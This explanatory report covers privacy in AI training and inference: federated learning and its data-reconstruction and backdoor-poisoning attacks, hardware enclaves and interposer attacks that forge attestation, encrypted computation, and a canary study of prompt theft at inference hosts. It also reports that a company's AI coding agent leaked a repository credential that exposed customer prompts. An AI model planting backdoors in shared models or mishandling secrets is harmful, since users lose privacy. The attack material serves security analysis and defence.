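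In the original secure aggregation protocol, every phone shares a mask with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of phones. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version in which each phone pairs with only a few others reduces the server's work from order $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ phones. Xu and colleagues still found secure aggregation notably slower, and used it for only two of their more than twenty models. For the others, users had to trust Google not to inspect individual updates on its server.

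Even a correctly computed sum of participants' updates can leak their text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary participant, who sees the shared model before and after a round. The attacker calculates the average update from the change in the model and subtracts their own part. The attack software then proposes sentences, computes the update each one would have caused, and checks whether the average contains it. Subtracting the effect of each confirmed sentence makes the others easier to find. In a test with 128 short sentences from four participants, the first pass recovered 51 exactly and later passes recovered another 49, with no false matches.

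Clipping made no difference to this attack, but every level of noise the researchers tried reduced exact recoveries to zero. Recovery also fell towards zero as the average included more text. Gboard combines updates from thousands of phones and adds noise, which makes it a much poorer target than, for example, four hospitals averaging their updates without noise.

### Privacy budgets and typing quality

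By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with differential privacy. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report privacy budgets from $\epsilon = 0.994$ to $\epsilon = 13.69$, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. At $\epsilon = 0.994$, an attacker who starts with even odds that a given phone took part in training can raise them to at most 2.7 to 1. At $\epsilon = 13.69$ the limit is about 880,000 to 1, which is a very weak formal guarantee.

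The protected unit is better than VaultGemma's, though, because it covers everything one phone contributes. A user who types their address a hundred times gets the same guarantee as one who types it once. The guarantee applies to each device, although Google describes it as protection for each user, so someone with two phones gets less protection.

Large populations make strong privacy guarantees much easier. In Brazil, Google used over 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds, which gave $\epsilon = 0.994$. In Portugal, where only about 0.8 million phones were available, Xu and colleagues had to let each take part up to eight times in just 530 rounds, and the guarantee was much weaker.

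The effect on typing was small. In live tests in the US, Brazil and India, the private models predicted the next word 0.1–0.4% more accurately than the non-private neural networks they replaced, although American users picked the suggestions slightly less often. In five European countries accuracy rose by about 8–12%, but the older models there were simple tables of word sequences. Pretraining on web text probably offset some of the harm from the noise.

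Google has since improved the pretraining with synthetic text. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a large model picked out public text that resembled phone conversations, rewrote articles as chats and invented new chats. Pretraining on this text improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% compared with ordinary web text, but much of that advantage disappeared once the models had also trained on phones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports faster training but only slightly higher final accuracy, and says that training on real typing remains critical. By then, every Gboard production model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee.

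### Why Google now uploads the text

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that moves Gboard's training to Google's servers. Phones encrypt their training text and upload it once. Only secure enclaves, which are meant to keep out even the server's operator, can decrypt the text and train the model on it. Before uploading, each phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may process its text. A key service, which also runs inside enclaves, gives the decryption keys only to those programs.

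This is a bigger change than moving only the averaging into an enclave, because all the training now happens there. Google still calls it federated learning, under a broader definition it adopted in 2024 that lets data leave the phone as long as users keep control of it.

| | Training on phones | Training in enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A model update | Encrypted text |
| Phones used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days of collection |
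| Most appearances by one phone in 5,000 rounds (English) | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy loss of the English model in live tests (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The older Japanese run used fewer than a quarter of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. Uploading text is much less work for a phone than training a model. Once all the uploads are on the server, the training program can use each one equally often and space its uses as far apart as possible, which reduces the noise the program needs.

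The last privacy figures are in zCDP, a different measure of privacy loss. A zCDP value of $\rho$ implies an epsilon of at most $\rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the English model's upper limit on epsilon falls from about 8.3 to 4.7. This is a smaller improvement than the threefold reduction Google advertises. The typing metrics stayed level in a test with 3.5 million phones per group.

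Outsiders can inspect the server's programs for the first time, but the text's secrecy now depends on the enclave hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses.

### Larger models and fewer participants

Google's keyboard models have stayed small partly because of the limits of phones. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) puts the practical limit for private training on phones at about 10 million weights. At four bytes per weight, a model of that size takes 40 MB, while one with a billion weights would take 4 GB. Each phone would have to download the larger model, hold it in memory along with the extra numbers that training needs, and send back an update of similar size. Daly and colleagues haven't gone beyond 10 million weights with the enclave system either, and they expect that much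 larger models will need graphics processors inside the enclaves.

For its larger proofreading model, Google avoids this limit by using small, privately trained models to identify which synthetic examples look most like real typing. The large model then trains on the synthetic text, with more weight on those examples.

Institutions with supercomputers can train far larger models together. In the US, the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons, have built a shared model called Chandler. They exchange and average weights, but each laboratory keeps its own documents. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on Llama models with up to 70 billion weights, using public scientific papers, and later training on the laboratories' own data. Carlson's slides, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*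 (2026), still list the 70-billion-weight federated run as unfinished. Federated training of the 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours, compared with 45 hours when one site trained on all the data.

Memory was the first obstacle here too, since one copy of the largest model takes about 130 GB and the averaging server needs several copies. Updates to the federated software largely solved the memory problem, but all the sites still have to stay synchronized, so a failure or long queue at one site delays the rest. In a separate project, researchers reserved more than 1,700 graphics processors on four supercomputers at the same time to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on chemistry tasks. The shared model beat every model trained on only one supercomputer's share of the data.

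Neither project has a privacy guarantee like Gboard's. Kotevska and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much shared weights leak in deployments of this size, and that the better differential privacy methods have only worked in controlled tests. The weapons laboratories rely on a signed agreement and reviews before release, which is reasonable for three partners who already trust each other but wouldn't suit millions of strangers.

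Strangers trained a still larger model, Covenant-72B, together over the internet, though on public web text. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with at least eight high-end processors could join. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It roughly matched Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in one place. Because there was no private text to protect, the organisers could inspect every contribution.

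### Poisoning an average that nobody can inspect

Secure aggregation helps an attacker because it prevents the server from inspecting individual contributions. If the server takes a plain average over 6,500 phones, an attacker can shift the shared model by a chosen amount by sending an update 6,500 times that size. The shift might add a backdoor, for example one that suggests a fraudulent web address after a particular phrase. Clipping would prevent such a large update, but it happens on the phone, and attackers can remove it from their own phone's software. The server then receives only the masked update and can compute only the total. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no suitable test data, so the damage may also go undetected in the finished model.

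One defense is to make each phone prove that its hidden update is within a size limit. The phone sends a commitment to each number in the update, which fixes the number without revealing it. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed numbers are within the limit without revealing anything else about them. The server can add up the commitments to check that they match the total of the updates.

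This works, but it takes a lot of computing. With updates of 262,000 numbers, the server in *RoFL* (2021) needed 19–20 seconds to process each participant. For 6,500 phones, that would be about 35 hours of computing per round, although many machines could share the work. Gboard's largest model in 2023 was 24 times bigger. To reduce the work, RoFL can instead check a random sample of the numbers in each update. If a harmful update has to break the limit in at least 0.5% of its numbers, checking about 3,700 numbers misses it less than once in 100 million attempts. Newer designs, including *Armadillo* (2025) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), prove limits on the length of the whole update as well as on its individual numbers.

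A size limit forces an attacker to control more phones, but it doesn't stop harmful updates that are small. Robust averaging tries to identify harmful updates and gives suspicious ones less weight. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset and favours updates that point in a similar direction to its own. Covenant-72B's organisers tested whether a sample of the contributions reduced the model's errors, and scaled all those they accepted relative to the median size. Both methods normally require access to individual updates. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to combine this kind of weighting with encryption. There is little evidence that this works at Gboard's scale, and the weighting may also reduce the influence of honest users whose updates are unusual.

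Google's enclave system prevents oversized updates because phones no longer compute updates. The program in the enclave does the clipping, so an attacker can't skip it, but the attacker can still upload poisoned text.

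## Keeping prompts private during inference: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and encrypted computation

Google's enclaves protect the text that trains Gboard's models. Prompts sent to a finished model also need protection, because the server normally has to hold them in readable form.

A provider can keep prompts private during inference by running the model on hardware that is meant to stop the operator from seeing the prompt while it is unencrypted, or by using cryptography that lets the server compute on data it cannot read. Apple, Meta and Google already use the hardware approach in consumer products. The cryptographic approach requires less trust in the machine, but it is still far too slow for a chatbot.

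Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's introduction to its own system, explains why a provider's promise not to look at users' data is weak protection. A software update may add logging that outsiders cannot detect. A load balancer (the machine that spreads traffic across servers) may record thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. During an outage, administrators use emergency access that is very hard to limit, and criminals try to steal the credentials for it.

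### How an enclave identifies its software

A secure enclave encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the processor. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. Newer servers protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with others. Intel calls this TDX and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can start and stop a protected one but is not supposed to be able to read its memory.

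The hospital also needs to know that it is talking to a real enclave with the right software inside. Remote attestation provides the evidence. When the software loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it, called a measurement, $m = H(\text{software})$. A key inside the chip then signs the measurement together with a public encryption key:

$$\text{report} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m, pk).$$

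The hospital's computer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that $m$ matches trusted software. It encrypts the letter with $pk$ only if both checks pass, and only the enclave has the matching private key. Any change the operator makes to the software changes the measurement, so the hospital's computer sends nothing.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Someone still has to read the code, and the user's device has to know which measurements to accept.

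### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs small models on its phones and computers, and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. The servers there use Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of its operating system. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for a server, and Apple's load balancer offers a small group that is likely to be free. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, because the request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. The request also carries a single-use credential with a blind signature, which means that Apple signed the credential without seeing it and cannot link it to a person later.
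2. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurement with a public log of approved software.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the settings. It then encrypts the key to this package separately for each server that passed the check. The relay and the load balancer never get the key.
4. One of the servers decrypts the request and runs the model. It has no remote login for administrators and no general logging tool. Only a fixed set of measurements and error reports can leave the machine.
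5. The server returns the answer and deletes the data. It encrypts its storage with keys that change at random with every restart and that it never saves, so a restart makes anything written there by mistake unreadable.

Outsiders can detect the removal of any entry from the log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can compute the measurement and look for flaws, but it may take up to 90 days after an entry appears to publish it, unless the relevant software update comes out sooner. A malicious version would therefore leave permanent evidence, but it might handle users' prompts for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

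The small group of servers in the first step protects against a more determined attacker. Someone who broke open one server could decrypt only a small share of requests, and couldn't steer a chosen person's prompts to it. To make tampering harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server, then checks the server again at the data centre with an outside observer present. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) is a formal audit document covering its controls over this provisioning for the year to April 2026.

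Users still have to trust Apple to some extent. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple therefore both runs the servers and certifies them as genuine. Its design makes it difficult to change the software secretly, but users have no independent chip maker to rely on.

### Meta, Google and NVIDIA

WhatsApp has a similar system for running AI features on messages without showing them to Meta. Trail of Bits audited it and found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one issue in which the encryption was sound, but the servers loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. These files had been treated as harmless settings. A malicious insider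 at Meta could have added one line telling the operating system to load extra code at startup, and users' phones would still have received the approved measurement. Trail of Bits also explains how Meta fixed the notable findings.

Google announced its counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own processors, and phones check the servers by attestation before sending data. Like Apple, Google designs the chips, runs the data centre and supplies the phone's operating system.

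Most other providers buy graphics processors from NVIDIA and combine NVIDIA's confidential computing mode with a protected virtual machine from Intel or AMD. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. The virtual machine receives the prompt and passes it to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection. If the model needs several graphics processors, the links between them are encrypted too. The client checks one attestation report for the virtual machine and another for the graphics processor, and the hardware releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. This arrangement can also protect a model's weights from the company that hosts the model.

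The loss of speed is small. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues, some of whom work at the enclave host Phala, measured it on NVIDIA's earlier Hopper processors. It was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models and long texts. Almost all the delay came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor. Large models spend more time calculating for each piece of data they move, so the delay is a smaller share of their total time.

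NVIDIA's protection depends on the main processor's enclave. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the protected virtual machine holds the prompt before the graphics processor does and has full authority to configure that processor. An attacker who gets into the virtual machine therefore doesn't need to attack NVIDIA's hardware.

Some of the largest model developers are also working on private inference. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a design for confidential inference. It covers graphics processors with their own enclave support, and ways to connect processors without it to an enclave on the main processor. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

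### Attacks with a circuit board

An enclave's memory sits in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, where only encryption protects it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups attacked the connection with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a $50 device on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). The device behaves normally while the server starts up, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the price of this device and the one used in WireTap, a similar attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, at $50 to $1,000.

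Both attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value under a given key. An attacker can't read an encrypted value directly, but can recognise it when it reappears. WireTap used this to build a dictionary that matched encrypted values with their contents. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause, and says that a fix would require new encryption hardware in the processor.

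In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this method to the DDR5 memory in current servers. They built the equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system to place the data they wanted on the one memory channel they were watching.

Their most valuable target was a key that Intel's enclaves use for attestation. To sign a message, the enclave picks a secret one-time number $k$ and processes it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits it fetches one entry from a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the enclave filled the table, then watched which ones it fetched. This gave them $k$. A signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, which satisfy

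$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n,$$

where $h$ is a fingerprint of the message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the private key. Anyone who knows $k$ can rearrange this to get the private key from a single signature:

$$d = (sk - h)\,r^{-1} \bmod n.$$

With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign attestation reports for software that ran outside any enclave. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a chatbot that appeared protected while its workload ran unprotected. For a hospital, this is worse than the exposure of one machine's memory, because the hospital's computer would do every check correctly and still send the letter to a fake enclave.

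DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits another omission. The processor can check that a value decrypts properly, but cannot check whether it is the latest value written to that address. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts that makes the memory module silently discard chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading the old contents. For example, when Intel's trusted firmware tries to write a blank table of memory addresses, the attacker's earlier data stays there and gives them access to any part of the memory.

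The researchers used this access to turn on a victim machine's debug mode. They couldn't write a chosen value into the victim's settings, because those settings use a different encryption key. But corrupting the settings at random set the right bit about half the time. The hypervisor could then copy out the readable memory and restore the original settings, leaving no sign in the victim's attestation. An optional stronger mode in Intel's processors prevents this attack, but attackers can still forge attestation reports for a machine of their own.

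Two attacks from November 2026 need no interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how Mior interferes with an AMD server as it starts up. The security processor normally fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. Mior diverts some of those writes to a graphics card the attacker controls, so part of the real table stays blank and the hypervisor can rewrite the protections. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one chip the researchers tested.

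| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Hardware attacked | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to install a $50 board | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access to install a board | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A dictionary for decoding encrypted values |
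| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret seed behind the chip's attestation key |
| DDRop, 2026 | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, readable memory and forged attestation |
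| Mior, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and write access to memory, and forged attestation |
| Skyfall, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Saved processor values and a disk-encryption key |

The chip makers treat physical attacks differently from other attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks like this are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD has, however, produced fixes for Mior and Skyfall, though it planned to supply the server makers' versions only in November and December 2026. Some machines will stay vulnerable until their owners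 install the fixes. The attack on EPYC Milan in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) may be the biggest problem for attestation because it exposes the underlying secret without anyone opening the server.

The importance of the physical attacks depends mainly on who controls the building. *TEE Anchor* argues that a guarded data centre protects fairly well, because the attacker has to install something on the machine. That seems right for ordinary criminals, but it is less reassuring about the people enclaves are supposed to exclude, since KU Leuven (2025) lists data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance among the possible routes in. Protection is weakest on networks where anybody can contribute a server from any location. Chuang and colleagues say that several of these networks have begun to verify where a processor is, or to accept only processors known to be in secure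 places.

### Phala and NEAR AI

Phala rents out models that run in enclaves. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises an encrypted route from the customer to a gateway and from there to the model, with an attestation report at each stage. Chuang and colleagues had already defeated dstack, the software toolkit underneath it, with their stolen Intel key. The intruder who got into Phala in 2026 used a much simpler method.

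In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many hosts, removed three of them after researchers found breaches at AI providers through secrets planted in prompts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three, but it links to Phala's "November preliminary incident report". Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says Phala was apparently one of them.

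According to Miller, who links to a later, more detailed report from Phala, the attack needed a way in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave's protection. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which skips protections to make testing easier and should never be used for customers' prompts. Miller concludes that the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. The breach therefore affected the service Phala sells as enclave-protected, but the intruder did not have to break the enclave hardware.

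Phala also had earlier warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported similar cases in which production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. A public scorecard, *Is private inference real yet?*, had put Phala in its lowest category because all of Phala's models failed the test for backdoors and debugging routes. Phala still received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, most of its traffic, until 11 November, and none after that.

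A customer who reaches a host through a reseller may never see an attestation report. In that case the reseller has to check it before every connection and refuse any server with debugging or bypass features turned on. Investigators can study an unchecked report later, but it doesn't protect the prompt.

NEAR AI, another enclave host, had a break-in the same month, but the cause was different. Its enclaves were on, but the software inside them was vulnerable. NEAR AI ran models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control route for updating the weights. Data sent to this route could run as code, so the route was supposed to require a password. Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. It relied on a separate proxy program to block outside requests, and a second bug let the attacker get past the proxy.

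NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on one server as it processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents that ran outside the enclaves. NEAR AI revoked sessions and credentials, fixed the flaw on all its servers and told the affected customers. It acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from faulty software inside the enclave.

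Because the code was public, outsiders could review it, but they didn't catch everything. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reported in August that the control routes had no password, and noted in September that only the proxy stood in front of them. It missed the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of dstack, which both companies' systems use. Apple and WhatsApp have much more money for this work, yet WhatsApp's auditors still found eight serious problems.

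### Adding numbers without seeing them

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the server's hardware. In homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts its numbers, the server calculates with the encrypted versions, and the hospital decrypts the result.

A toy version with small numbers shows the idea. The hospital's secret key is 1009. To encrypt a digit $m$, it picks a small random number $r$ and a larger one $q$, and computes

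$$c = m + 10r + 1009q.$$

To decrypt, the hospital takes the remainder after dividing by 1009 and keeps the last digit. With $r = 2$ and $q = 57$, the digit 3 becomes 57,536. With $r = 4$ and $q = 31$, the digit 5 becomes 31,324. The server adds these and gets 88,860 without access to the original digits. The hospital divides by 1009, gets a remainder of 68 and keeps the last digit, 8.

Multiplication can increase the noise until decryption gives the wrong answer. With random noise added to hide them, the digits 3 and 5 become 23 and 45 before the multiples of 1009 are added. Their product is 1,035, which is larger than the key. Decryption keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1009, which is 26, and so gives the digit 6, although 3 × 5 ends in 5. Real schemes use far larger numbers and can manage many multiplications before this happens, but eventually the server has to reduce the noise.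 It does this by bootstrapping, which runs the decryption steps on data that stays encrypted. Bootstrapping is slow, and a deep neural network needs it repeatedly.

Secure multiparty computation splits each number between servers instead. Suppose two servers use arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The hospital splits 3 into 61 and 42, and 5 into 88 and 17. The first server holds 61 and 88, which add up to 49 after wrapping. The second holds 42 and 17, which add up to 59. Each server receives only random-looking numbers, but the two servers' totals add up to 108, which wraps around to 8, the sum of 3 and 5.

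Here too, multiplication is harder, because each server has only part of each number. A common solution is to prepare random numbers $a$, $b$ and their product $c$ in advance, and split these between the servers too. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the servers reveal $u = x - a$ and $v = y - b$ to each other, which gives nothing away as long as they use $a$ and $b$ only once. They then compute shares of

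$$xy = c + ub + va + uv.$$

The servers have to exchange messages for every layer of multiplications. Privacy also depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so the hospital would want different companies to run them.

### Why a language model is expensive to encrypt

Much of a language model's work is multiplication by its weights. The server has the weights, so only one side of each multiplication is secret, which takes less computation than when both are. Attention, the part of the model that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, is harder because it compares numbers that all come from the prompt, so both sides are secret. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the prompt's length, reaching about half a million per attention unit for a letter of 1,000 tokens.

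The model then has to turn each comparison score $s_j$ into a share of its attention:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The homomorphic schemes used for neural networks offer addition and multiplication, but not exponentials or division. The server has to approximate these. One way to compute the exponential is

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{64}\right)^{64},$$

which takes six squarings in a row. At $x = -2$ it gives 0.131 instead of 0.135. More squarings would improve the accuracy, but each uses up more of the room for noise. Every layer of the model needs this calculation, a division and other functions that bend the numbers in ways multiplication cannot.

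With multiparty computation, the servers can compare and divide numbers more directly, but they need many rounds of messages. If a step takes 1,000 rounds and each takes 40 milliseconds across the internet, the servers spend 40 seconds waiting for messages.

Researchers have greatly reduced these costs. *PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used three servers and took five minutes to generate each token. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced NEXUS, a homomorphic encryption system that removes the back-and-forth messages. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) ran the same small model on one graphics processor. *Cachemir* (2026) applied homomorphic encryption to a model large enough to be useful as an assistant, partly by reusing encrypted results from earlier tokens.

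| System | Method | Model | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | Multiparty computation, three servers | LLaMA-7B, 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes per token | Nearly 2 GB for an eight-token prompt |
| NEXUS, 2025 | Homomorphic encryption | BERT-base, 110 million weights | 37 seconds per passage | 164 MB |
| THOR, 2025 | Homomorphic encryption | BERT-base, 110 million weights | About 10 minutes per 128-token passage | — |
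| Cachemir, 2026 | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion weights | Under 100 seconds per token | — |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. BERT also processes a whole passage at once, for example to classify it, instead of writing text, so it has no time per token. Still, at 100 seconds per token, a 200-token summary of the hospital's letter would take more than five hours. An unprotected 8-billion-weight model on one graphics processor can write it in seconds. Encrypted computation is more realistic for short jobs with small models, such as sorting letters by subject overnight.

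### What remains visible

Neither approach hides that the hospital sent a request, or when. Apple's relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the prompt, while Apple's load balancer sees roughly which model the request needs but not the address. In a review of Google's Private AI Compute, the security company NCC Group found that timing in the equivalent relay could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users adds noise.

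Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate size, and chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that an eavesdropper can often infer the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the packets travel outside it. Providers can add random padding or send larger blocks, but this uses more data or slows the reply. A homomorphic system that returns one token at a time also lets the server count the tokens in the answer.

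The model's reply needs protection too. Venice, a reseller of private inference, encrypted prompts all the way to the enclave, but sent the key for encrypting the reply outside that protection, in a part of the request that Venice's own server rewrote every time. Miller explains that an insider or intruder on that server could have substituted a different key and read the replies, which in the hospital's case would be summaries of the letters. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

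The encryption ends once the answer reaches the right person. The hospital's software may then copy the summary into an ordinary log. Neither method stops a model from repeating memorised text or a customer from using the answers for distillation.

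## Stolen prompts at inference providers: the 2026 canary study

A hospital that uses neither an enclave nor encrypted computation has to send its letters to a server that can read them. It then depends on promises such as zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after processing. In 2026 the security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts by planting bait in about two million of them and watching for anyone who used it. Intruders were stealing prompts from three hosts without the hosts' knowledge. Some resellers were logging prompts, and one Chinese AI laboratory was opening the links in them, even when the sender had asked for zero retention.

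### How a planted secret identifies a leak

HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. From July to November, the team sent widely used AI services prompts that each contained a unique web link and login details. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists passwords and server names among the bait. The most revealing items were keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company. Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that these keys worked but the accounts were empty. Dragos recorded every action taken by anyone who logged in.

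Nobody could plausibly guess one of these planted secrets, or canaries. If each canary is a random number of 128 bits, the chance that a single guess matches any of two million canaries is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{2^{128}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-33}.$$

Anyone who uses a canary must have got it from a copy of the prompt. Dragos put a different canary in every request and recorded the request's model, route and privacy setting, so the team could also tell from a login which request had leaked. If the team had sent the same canary to two hosts, it could not have told from a login which one had leaked it.

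A leak is harder to trace when the request passed through several companies. A gateway such as OpenRouter sends the request to a host, which may pass it on again. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing routes. Suppose they send one canary through a gateway to host A, another through the same gateway to host B, and a third straight to host A. If someone uses the first and third but never the second, the leak is probably at host A or at a company behind it.

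Dragos also traced the routes, using what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference", a reference to the common tool that lists the machines between two points on a network. Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own and the reply therefore showed the chain of companies. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that several hundred of about 2,000 routes included a system Dragos couldn't identify.

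### Intruders at three hosts

The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, the intruder stole all of the couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October. Each key was in only one request. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the keys were in requests the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies rightly calls this an interpretation, since the keys could also have been in a log of failed requests.

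If Dragos is right, zero data retention could not have protected those prompts, because the thief had a copy before the host had anything to delete. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests had zero retention turned on, but Moore writes that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed the accounts' stored files, searched the AWS services that hold passwords, and tried to switch on AI models at the owner's expense. They also tried to add new users, which would have let them keep using the account after the owner cancelled the stolen key. One attacker apparently had access to two of the hosts at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November that attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, to check which stolen keys still worked. The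 hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

In *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, Faisal (2026) describes how Together AI, another host, lost prompts in a different way. The company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository in public code. An automated scan caught the mistake and Together AI withdrew the code, but an intruder had found the credential and downloaded the samples. The intruder searched them for logins and tried the ones they found, including five that belonged to Dragos.

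Together AI disclosed the theft on 21 November. It hired forensic investigators, went to the police, and said it understood that the samples had since been deleted. It was still checking whether they contained real credentials or personal data. It now uses credentials that expire quickly or give less access, checks all proposed code changes for secrets, and makes zero data retention the default for new accounts. The dates fit Dragos's earliest break-in, although Dragos has named none of its three hosts. Unlike in the October case, deleting the prompts would have prevented this theft.

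### Sellers who kept the prompts

Some of the people who read Dragos's prompts were entitled to receive them, because an open marketplace for inference sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers undercut the others and logged the prompts they received. These sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to Dragos's servers as an administrator.

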